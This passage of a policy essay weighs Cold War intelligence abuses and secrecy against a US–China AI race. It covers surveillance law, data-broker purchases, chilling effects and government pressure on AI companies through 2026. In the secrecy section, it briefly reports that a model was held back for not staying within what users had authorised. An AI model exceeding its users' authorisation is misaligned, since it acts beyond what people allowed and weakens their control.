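In March 1971 burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they stole to newspapers. The next month the FBI closed the four COINTELPRO programmes still running, "for security reasons". Lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act then forced the release of more files on them, according to EBSCO's research guide. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in *The New York Times* that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the Senate set up the Church Committee the following month.

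*Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), the Church Committee's first major report, covered plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, among others. The committee accepted that fear of communism helped to explain the plots but denied that it justified them. "The United States must not adopt the tactics of the enemy", it wrote in the epilogue, adding that each use of wrong means lessens the strength that makes Americans free.

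The Church Committee's final report, in April 1976, dealt with surveillance at home. The CIA opened nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, and the National Security Agency obtained millions of private telegrams from 1947 to 1975. The FBI at one time kept a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. The committee found tactics "unworthy of a democracy", some of them reminiscent of totalitarian regimes. It rejected the view that "justice and fair play have no place" in the struggle against the enemies of freedom, which seems to answer Doolittle.

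The senators also distinguished these activities from earlier abuses such as the internment of Japanese Americans, whose victims knew who had harmed them and could at least go to court. Someone who lost a job or a marriage because of an anonymous letter might never suspect the FBI.

Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees in both houses and, in October 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 1972 that the government needed a warrant for wiretaps in domestic security cases, as *Curtailment of the National Security State* (2019) describes. The ruling left open what the government could do about foreign powers and their agents. The 1978 Act, which Congress has since loosened, required an order from a special court for most foreign-intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The government had to show probable cause that the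 target was a foreign power or its agent, and it could not treat an American as an agent solely because of activities protected by the First Amendment.

### Did the system correct itself?

Defenders of the American system can point out that reporters, judges and senators exposed some of the government's most closely guarded secrets and then changed the law, all while thousands of Soviet warheads were aimed at the United States. Soviet citizens could not have held public hearings on the KGB. The political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues that American distrust of the state limited how far the country militarised. The United States came out of the Cold War with free elections and courts that could rule against the president, which counts against the strong conclusion that such methods make victory worthless.

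Critics answer that the correction came very late. COINTELPRO ran for almost 15 years, the CIA's letter-opening for 20 and the collection of telegrams for 28. The officials who should have stopped the FBI did not. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what it was doing, and another that he could not have stopped it. Congress had never held a substantial inquiry into the FBI's domestic intelligence work before the Church Committee. Burglars, rather than officials, exposed COINTELPRO, three years after King's death. The Church Committee found at least three more operations of the same kind that took place after the FBI officially closed the program.

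Both sides describe the same events, but the critics better explain how the correction happened. It depended on stolen files, leaks and a Congress that Watergate had made suspicious of the executive. The record omits programmes that nobody exposed, so it probably makes exposure look more reliable than it was. Many of the people involved were permanently harmed, but the defenders are right that much of the damage to institutions proved reversible. This counts against premise 4 if the premise is that institutional damage always lasts.

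The timing also weakens the promise to withdraw emergency measures once the contest is won. Americans reined in the FBI and the CIA in the middle of the Cold War, after Vietnam and Watergate had destroyed much of their trust in the government.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

As in the Cold War, officials competing with China over AI fear total defeat, and the tools they build for use against foreigners could again be used at home. In August 1975 Church said on television that the government's ability to intercept foreign messages "could be turned around on the American people", leaving them no privacy. The blog post *Church Committee report* (2019) reproduces his remarks. An AI system that searches Chinese communications for threats could search American ones just as easily. Eisenhower's worry about federal money and scientists also applies to a government that depends on a few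 AI companies for both advice and technology.

The comparison fails on how much labour surveillance needs. In a random sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases, the Church Committee found informants in 83 per cent and electronic surveillance in only 5 per cent. The Bureau had to recruit informants to attend meetings and pay agents to read their reports, which limited how many citizens it could watch closely. Language models can read millions of messages with few staff. Fewer employees would then know enough to refuse or to tell a reporter, and much of the correction in the 1970s began with leaked or stolen documents. AI systems can keep detailed logs for a court or congressional committee to inspect, but only if someone requires the logs and gives inspectors access.

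A race to superintelligence may also move faster than the Cold War, which lasted more than forty years and gave Americans time to discover the abuses and pass new laws before it ended. If one country could gain a decisive advantage through superintelligence within a few years, a correction that took 15 years would come too late to affect how the government used that advantage. A short race might mean a short emergency, but the winning government would then hold far more power than the FBI ever had, and would have to give some of it up.

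## Secrecy

COINTELPRO lasted almost 15 years because hardly anyone outside the FBI knew about it. If an AI race makes the government more secretive, voters and courts will find it harder to notice the race's other effects. But a country in such a race also has legitimate reasons to keep secrets, most obviously to prevent theft.

### From fear of theft to classified work

A trained AI model consists largely of weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Methods are harder to guard, because a researcher can remember an idea and share it with a rival. Rivals can also learn from a model without breaking in, through distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency,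 CISA, have issued a joint advisory about China-based companies that distill American companies' models on an industrial scale.

A company that fears theft will limit which employees can access the model weights or learn about new methods. A government that shares that fear may want to choose those employees itself, through security clearances. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. A similar rule for laboratory staff would exclude many of the people who build American AI, because the companies recruit worldwide.

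Clearances can also become a test of opinions. The historian Wellerstein describes in *Documents from Restricted Data* how the US Navy refused to clear Arthur Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because he had signed petitions it thought too radical. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, overrode the Navy. He thought scientists who might be security risks were sometimes better inside the project, where they would be sworn to secrecy and watched. So a government that is racing may also become less strict about politics, because it needs the talent.

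The surest way to prevent distillation of a model is to never let outsiders use it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) predicted that companies would keep their best models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but a company that can use such a model to speed up its own research has an obvious reason not to share it.

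*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally, with limited outside oversight. When a company releases a model, the public usually learns what it can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) finds it unclear whether companies assess their internal models in the same way as released ones.

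The government could go further and classify the research itself. The proposal for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI is a step towards this, and Katzke and Futerman object that a hurried secret project would lack public authority. For now, private companies build the leading American models, and they have a strong reason to publicise what those models can do because they want to attract customers.

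### What companies and officials withheld in 2026

The best-known restrictions of 2026 began in June. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with the order about foreign nationals. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI called this temporary and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

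Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Google has limited initial access to Gemini 4 Carbon, which can find flaws in software, while evaluating safeguards.

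These cases give premise 2 only modest support. People knew that each model existed and roughly why it was unavailable to them. The companies and officials worried mainly about hackers and unreliable behaviour, and only the order about foreign nationals looks much like an attempt to compete with other countries.

The handling of recent discoveries about encryption comes closer to real secrecy. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that an American official declined to name the companies. The nature of the discoveries remained unclear. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that officials or companies had briefed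 him. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes him: "Yes, it's a big deal. No, we can't give you all the details yet."

The agencies had a good reason to say so little. Security researchers commonly report a weakness privately so that someone can fix it before attackers learn of it, and they would do this even without a rivalry with China.

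### What citizens lose

Voters cannot consent to a policy they have never heard of, and most of their representatives cannot question officials about it. If the government secretly acquired a model that could read encrypted messages, candidates could not campaign for limits on its use, and reporters could not ask whether any limits were working.

Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. Two days before the agencies' warning, Anthropic published a different finding. It had used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical attack on a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reports that independent cryptographers who reviewed the work concluded that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. Their review let readers judge how serious the threat was.

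Nobody outside a small circle can do the same for the secret discovery. The NSA said the discovery posed a "significant threat" alongside quantum computing, while the joint statement said recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, but the public cannot judge how urgent the problem is. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods without saying whether anyone had weakened them.

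Officials can also use secrecy to hide failures. In 1993 Senator John Kerry said that a Senate inquiry into missing prisoners of war had gone through thousands of pages of documents. He thought that at most a couple of hundred pages still needed to be secret, and that officials had more often used classification "to hide negative political information". In an AI race, an official who had exaggerated China's progress could classify the evidence and truthfully say that publishing it would help Beijing.

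Complaints like Kerry's led Congress to create the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York. In 1997 the Moynihan Commission concluded that the secrecy system neither protected nor released information well. It described secrecy as a form of regulation that presidents had built largely through executive orders, with limited involvement from Congress. It also argued that the government had to keep fewer secrets to protect the important ones, because people stop respecting classification when everything is classified.

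*The Cult of Secrecy*, Weinstein's review of Moynihan's later book, gives figures of over six million classified documents a year and about three million vetted people. Nobody has measured how much of the material deserved protection. Twenty years after the report, in testimony reproduced by Unredacted, a witness from the National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified records, told Congress of estimates that 75 or even 90 per cent did not. These are informed guesses, but even half the lower figure would mean that officials routinely hid things for no good reason. The witness also said that most of the Commission's recommendations, including a law to govern classification, never took effect.

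Current figures are no better. *Personnel Security Clearances*, a December 2025 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that more than 60 per cent of the 2024 clearance data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete.

Secrecy can shrink, however. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits President Bill Clinton's 1995 order with the declassification of about 400 million pages.

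### The Manhattan Project and information born secret

Supporters of a national AI project often hold up the Manhattan Project as a model, but according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, only seven or eight lawmakers knew about the atomic bomb when Congress secretly passed $800 million for it. When House Speaker Sam Rayburn caught one of them talking to a reporter, he appealed to the reporter's patriotism to stop the story.

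A somewhat wider group had heard hints. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, wrote in a memorandum that officials had mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in secret sessions. Patterson (1945) added that members of Congress had learned a good deal from their constituents, unsurprisingly, since one plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed about 75,000 people. Members of Congress could not have judged the project from hints and gossip.

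Senator Harry Truman did ask questions about the spending. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* describes how Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded him to stop investigating. Even as vice-president, Truman didn't learn the details until he succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945. He had less than four months to think about the bomb before the United States used it on Hiroshima. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing its design to Moscow, so the Soviet government knew far more about it than almost anyone in Congress.

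Defenders can reply that the country was at war and that the public would have agreed. In August 1945 a Gallup poll found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings. But approval after the event is a poor substitute for consent, because the public could no longer choose otherwise. Officials who expect the public to approve afterwards also have little reason to consult it.

After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon proposed a plan for civilian control that Wellerstein, in *Liminal 1946* (2013), calls much freer and less secret. A section of McMahon's bill on "Dissemination of Information" required officials to release technical information "with the utmost liberality", as far as policy allowed. Then news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet embassy clerk in Canada, had exposed a spy ring. By the time Truman signed the bill in August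 1946, Congress had replaced that section with one on "Control of Information", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The new section created a category called "restricted data". It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the fissionable material (uranium or plutonium) that fuels them, and using that material to generate power, except data that officials have cleared for release. Restricted data is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out on her own, whereas a document ordinarily becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this rule to the Manhattan Project, where officials gave little thought to the principles of classification until they wanted to release something near the end of the war. Congress kept the rule in the Atomic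 Energy Act of 1954, which also allowed private companies to own reactors.

The best-known case involving the rule began in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the rule violates the First Amendment.

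A born-secret rule for AI would affect many more people than the one for nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and huge industrial plants, whereas a graduate student can find a better way to train a model on a rented computer. Under the rule, she might commit a crime by describing it to her class. The rule would probably slow innovation, and it would give officials control over a field in which people have published freely for decades.

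### Debating a weapon without its blueprints

Defenders of secrecy answer that citizens do not need to know how to build a weapon to have a view about it. Days after Hiroshima, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, a history of the bomb project by Henry Smyth, a physicist who had taken part in it. Smyth explained the general physics and how officials had organised the work, but left out how to design a bomb. He wrote in the preface that responsibility for policy rests with citizens, who can exercise it wisely only if they are informed.

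Americans argued about nuclear weapons for decades without seeing the blueprints. They debated fallout from tests, and in 1963 the Senate approved a treaty banning atmospheric tests. In 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the arms race. A democracy in an AI race could likewise keep its model weights and training methods secret while openly debating what it should build and who should control it.

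Some policy does depend on secret details, and for that policy defenders rely on committees whose members are allowed to see them. The 1946 Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the civilian commission in charge of the bomb to keep it fully informed. A similar committee for AI could employ its own engineers, question laboratory heads in private and refuse money for a project it thought reckless. It would provide much better oversight than Rayburn and his handful of colleagues did.

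Cleared legislators can still be weak overseers. In 2003, after a briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and felt unable to evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff. A member who objects to a secret programme also cannot tell voters why. Committee members can also become attached to the programmes they oversee. McMahon himself, as chairman of the Joint Committee, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb.

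### When a capability is the policy question

The distinction between technical detail and policy worked well for the atomic bomb, partly because everyone had seen what the bomb could do, but it worked badly for the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the government's scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, secretly recommended against a crash programme to develop one. The main policy question was whether to seek a weapon that might be a thousand times more powerful, and the public could not discuss it without knowing that such a weapon might be possible. A senator on the Joint Committee let the secret slip on television in November. Truman announced at the end of January that work would go ahead, so the public had less than three months to debate it, with very little information.

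Powerful AI is likely to raise the same difficulty often. If a laboratory had a model that could do most office work, voters would want to know before choosing a government to set taxes and run schools. The model's ability is a technical fact, but tax and school policy would depend on it.

A developer can often reveal a capability without revealing how to reproduce it. Google restricted who could use Gemini 4 Carbon but published its scores. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* lists 88.2 per cent on a test of finding software flaws and 54.8 per cent on a test of exploiting them. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose the capabilities of internal models too, as well as how they use the models, what safeguards they apply and who is in charge. Developers could put some of this in public documents and the more sensitive parts in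 private reports to regulators.

But news of a capability can help a rival, as DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests. A government that believed a few months' lead would decide the race would have good reason to hide what its best model could do. Even if a committee had full access, voters would still be choosing a government without knowing about the most important decision it faced.

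The distinction therefore justifies secrecy about weights and training methods better than secrecy about capabilities. A government can keep weights and training methods secret with little harm to self-government. It can also justify keeping a capability secret for a short time while someone repairs a dangerous weakness, as with the encryption discovery, if a court or committee can end the secrecy. The justification is weakest for a capability that gives the government more power over its own citizens, because the officials who decide whether to keep it secret are also the ones who would use it.

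## Surveillance of a country's own citizens

Governments have had the raw material for monitoring their own citizens for years. Phones log where their owners go, people publish opinions under their own names, and microphones are cheap. But governments lacked the staff to read everything and work out which records belonged to the same person. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 100,000 informers for a population of 16 million.

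Suppose a million people each write 2,000 words a day in messages and posts. A clerk who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take almost 17,000 clerks. At $200 a day each, they would cost over $3 million a day. Companies charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of one, and a day's messages and posts would be about 2.7 billion tokens. At a dollar per million tokens, a model could read them all for less than $3,000.

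Linking records is also getting easier. In October the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, asked companies for ideas for a platform that would recognise when records from different sources refer to the same firm. This would save analysts from matching the records by hand, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Seeks Industry Input on Economic Security Data Platform*. The platform would cover companies, but similar software can match records about citizens.

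### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To search for evidence of a crime, police generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect the search to produce evidence. But they need a warrant only if their actions count as a search. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that since 1967, courts have decided this largely by asking whether the government has intruded on a reasonable expectation of privacy.

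In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Court applied this rule, called the third-party doctrine, in 1976 to bank records and in 1979 to the phone numbers a person dials. Applied strictly today, the doctrine would let the government read anyone's email without a warrant, because a company stores it.

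The Court began to limit the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, partly because people can hardly live without a phone and carrying one is not sharing their movements in the ordinary sense. It left open whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of records.

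The US Supreme Court settled that question in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google search for every phone within 150 metres of the bank during a one-hour period. Google's records could place a phone to within about 20 metres, every two minutes. The Court ruled that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in such records, even for a short period and even when a company holds them. Three justices dissented. The majority left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in this case was valid.

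### Buying the records instead

In both cases, police had compelled a company to hand over records. Agencies can also buy location records from data brokers, which collect them from phone apps and sell them to advertisers. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* notes that courts have not squarely decided whether buying the records is constitutionally the same as demanding them.

In June 2023 ODNI declassified a report in which a panel of the intelligence agencies' own senior advisers warned about these purchases. The panel found that the agencies were collecting a "significant amount" of commercial data, according to Pompilio (2023), in *ODNI Report Reveals 'Significant' Privacy Concerns for U.S. Citizens*. It said the data covered nearly everyone and was so sensitive that agencies could once have obtained it, if at all, only by targeting someone for a reason. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI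 Report on Intelligence Agencies' Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, adds that the agencies did not know how much they were collecting or what they were doing with it.

ODNI issued rules for the intelligence agencies in 2024, and in September 2026 it published its first statistics on their data purchases. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) wants Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose its purchases too. In March, FBI director Kash Patel told senators that the bureau buys commercial data and had gained "some valuable intelligence" from it. FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on 'data broker loophole' used by FBI* reports that a spokesperson later said Patel had not confirmed buying Americans' location data.

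Senator Tom Cotton defended the purchases at the same hearing. He argued that if anyone can buy the data, the FBI should use it to find child molesters and cartel leaders. His argument is reasonable for a single suspect, but the government, unlike an advertiser who buys the same records, can arrest people or refuse them security clearances.

Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the Court's reasoning should also cover purchases, since people do not knowingly share their movements with a broker when they install a flashlight app. But they expect the courts to take years, partly because agencies buy data in secret and people rarely learn of a purchase they could challenge. They want Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. A broader House bill from the Republicans Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert would require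 a warrant for data held by brokers and restrict face and number-plate searches, according to Biometric Update's *US bill would require warrants for digital surveillance, biometric searches*.

### A profile of one engineer

Suppose an agency wants to know whether Ruth, an American engineer at an AI laboratory, is loyal. It buys location records for every phone that regularly visits the laboratory. The records don't include names, but one phone is at Ruth's address overnight. That phone has been to the Chinese consulate twice. Ruth has posted criticism of the limits on selling chips to China, and a microphone on a lamp post records her telling a colleague that the AI race is a mistake. A language model combines all this and rates her as sympathetic to China.

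| What the agency does | Does it need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Buys phone location records | Agencies act as if they don't, and courts have not settled it |
| Identifies Ruth's phone from where it spends the night | No separate warrant, if the purchase was lawful |
| Demands the same records from a phone company or Google | Yes, except in an emergency |
| Reads her public posts | No |
| Reads her private messages | Generally yes |
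| Records her in the street | Probably not if passers-by can easily hear her, but probably yes if she has taken care to speak privately |
| Combines the records and rates her loyalty | No established rule requires one |

The agency could therefore complete the profile without asking a judge. Yet Ruth went to the consulate for a visa to visit her husband's parents, and many loyal Americans share her opinions about chips and the race. ODNI (2024) acknowledged that data which seems harmless piece by piece can raise serious privacy concerns "in the aggregate".

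The Privacy Act of 1974 does address the last step, by barring federal agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, such as free speech. But it exempts records relevant to authorised law enforcement, and an agency would probably describe Ruth's file as a counter-espionage inquiry.

### How rivalry becomes a reason to watch citizens

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (August 2026) that America's adversaries "are actively exploiting our free and open society". Officials who believe this have reasons to watch their own citizens. Spies recruit insiders, so protecting a laboratory means checking its staff. Foreign propagandists pose as Americans online, so finding them means reading posts by real Americans too.

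Chinese espionage is a real threat. *The New York Times* reported in October that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at a major Nvidia customer was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The officials said she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. But investigators can pursue such a suspicion by watching particular people, without screening the public.

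Surveillance powers aimed at foreigners can also reach citizens. Section 702 allows agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to Americans. The law lapsed in June, but collection continues under existing court orders. In *Congress Has One Chance to Require a Warrant*, Ruiz (2026) writes that the FBI misused this authority 278,000 times, in searches that covered protesters, journalists and donors to a congressional campaign.

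Most of the documented AI monitoring in 2025 and 2026 was justified on grounds other than the race against autocracy. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses facial recognition and number-plate data to find immigrants it wants to deport. KIOS's *Your data is everywhere. The government is buying it without a warrant* (2026) reports that ICE also watches protesters and people who film its agents. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for apparent support for Hamas, so that it could cancel their visas.

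Police justify most other systems as a way to fight crime. The British government announced ten more facial recognition vans in August 2025. Flock's cameras in American cities are also meant to catch criminals, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that more than 50 agencies had searched Flock's records in connection with protests.

Clear cases of surveillance justified by pointing to China are harder to find. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students who had links to the Communist Party or studied in critical fields, but this was a visa policy, and there is no public evidence that the department used AI to choose the students. In February 2025 the Justice Department even disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence.

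The public record therefore gives premise 2 little support on surveillance so far. AI monitoring has spread in the United States more because of immigration and crime than because of the AI race. The record is weaker evidence about counter-espionage, which agencies conduct in secret. A database built to find immigrants or burglars can also later be used to find people who sympathise with China. Patel (2026) warns in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon could use its access to commercial language models to surveil Americans.

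### Whether people censor themselves

Surveillance can damage self-government even if nobody is arrested. People who think the government is watching may avoid reading lawful material or keep their opinions to themselves, which researchers call a chilling effect.

Jon Penney, a legal scholar, studied whether people read less about sensitive topics after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much internet traffic the NSA collected. Using 32 months of data, he compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the leaks. Views had climbed to about 3 million a month just before the leaks, and fell to about 2.2 million within two months. Views of articles on less sensitive subjects did not fall in the same way.

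Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised the numbers just before the leaks. Penney's comparison articles help less with this problem, because a bombing would not send many readers to them. But Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern in Google searches. They had people rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble, and tracked searches for those terms in 11 countries. After the leaks, people searched less for terms they might have expected to get them into trouble with the American government.

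Elizabeth Stoycheff tested speech more directly, in an experiment with 255 people. She reminded some of them that the government monitors the internet, then asked everyone whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. Among those who thought the monitoring was justified, the reminder reduced willingness to comment when they believed most others disagreed with them. If this holds outside the experiment, surveillance discourages people from voicing minority opinions, which a democracy needs to hear.

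The closest evidence on rivalry with China comes from a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Yu Xie and colleagues conducted it around the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Of the scientists surveyed, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The figures may overstate the fear because the scientists chose whether to respond, and respondents were reacting to prosecutions as well as monitoring. Still, frightening researchers away would make it harder for a country to compete with China.

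We can't tell from these studies how much people would change their behaviour if AI read everything they wrote. People might get used to it, as many have got used to companies tracking them. Or they might become more cautious than Wikipedia's readers were in 2013, because those readers could still assume that no official would have time to look at them.

### Could AI make surveillance narrower?

Defenders of surveillance can accept much of this and still point out that a democracy has to catch spies. A spy like Klaus Fuchs could now copy a model's weights, and investigators with a warrant could read his messages.

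AI could even protect privacy when agents have a warrant for someone's email. The agents may have to read thousands of irrelevant messages, about things like medical appointments or a divorce, to find the few the warrant covers. A model could read the whole account and show them only those few.

But this benefit depends on whom the model examines. Suppose it is right 99 per cent of the time about whether someone is a spy. If it screens a million people, 100 of whom are spies, it will flag 99 spies and about 10,000 innocent people. If judges have first narrowed the search to 200 people, half of them spies, the same model will flag 99 spies and one innocent person. However, judges can approve warrants only for people whom somebody already suspects, and a careful spy may give no cause for suspicion. Screening everyone might find her, but it would also mean investigating about 10,000 innocent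 people.

In *Chatrie*, Google had to search for everyone who had been near the bank, but it first gave police location data without names and identified only three people at the end. A search can therefore cover many people even when officials learn the identities of only a few. An AI system could search a whole country's messages in the same way, and its operators could truthfully say that no human had read most of them.

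AI would narrow surveillance only if a judge approved the search before the model read anything and the model deleted whatever fell outside the warrant. Someone independent of the agency would also have to test how often the model is wrong and check its logs to see whether officials had changed what it looks for. Agencies would have to resist using the savings to watch more people, and a law requiring warrants for purchased data would help. Such a law would hinder counter-espionage little where investigators already have a suspect, but it would stop them from buying location data on everyone near a laboratory in the hope of finding one.

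## State direction and the concentration of control over AI

State direction takes some decisions about what to build away from an AI company, whereas an agency that only watches the company's staff leaves those decisions alone. State direction has several forms, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the government does | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Pays for a product or service | Doesn't sign |
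| Procurement condition | Buys only from companies that accept its terms | Gives up federal business |
| Compulsory order | Tells a company to do something or stop | Challenges the order in court |
| Equity stake | Owns part of the company, sometimes with a veto | Refuses to sell the shares |
| Single national project | Brings the leading teams into one programme | Stays out, and may lose staff, chips and customers |
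| Nationalisation | Takes over the company | Sues |

The ranking is only rough, because a small stake without voting rights gives a government less control than an order to take a product off the market.

### Contracts, conditions and orders

The US government already buys a lot of AI. Harris and Cho record in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four companies signed Defense Department contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. In a June memo, the president called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to protect the most advanced models from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

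A customer as large as the federal government can set conditions. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company insisted on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons. Contractors became more cautious, but Harris and Cho also note a surge in public use of Anthropic's Claude models, so a company can survive the loss of federal business.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents issue compulsory orders to private companies for national defence. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report the results of safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. But in June 2026 his administration used export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and lifted them after 18 days.

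Trump also set up a system in June for officials to examine advanced models before release. It is formally voluntary, but Conner (2026) calls it "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. By mid-October the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

### Voluntary promises and private threats

On 29 September 2026 executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because Trump ordered officials the same day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", whatever the system can do. The one-page accord's promises include safety controls, a team to check that they work, and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed to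 hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord appears to have no legal force.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It is not a research laboratory. Clayton cited the race as the reason for the work. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him: "The risk of not being first is high."

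All this looks like the light regulation Trump says he wants. But he also told Time magazine that his guardrail on AI companies was the Justice Department, as Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reports. In November he told *60 Minutes* that the department had warned the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail" for doing "something bad with AI". He would not name the executive, but he agreed that the warning had changed everything, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026).

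If Trump's account is accurate, his officials changed a major company's behavior without issuing an order that a court could review. Premise 3 applies more clearly to this threat than to a Pentagon contract, because voters don't know whom the threat affected or what it changed.

The Justice Department has since announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memo cites protecting American leadership in AI as a reason for the work. An executive under investigation might reasonably wonder whether helping the country win the AI race would help her case.

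The government has also influenced who runs an AI company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November, after admitting an affair with a former executive of a customer, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it directly. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Act as leverage on Nvidia. A Pentagon official denied this, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened. Officials cited national security, but the scandal was also dragging down the stock market, so the race was at most part of their motive.

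### Part-owners

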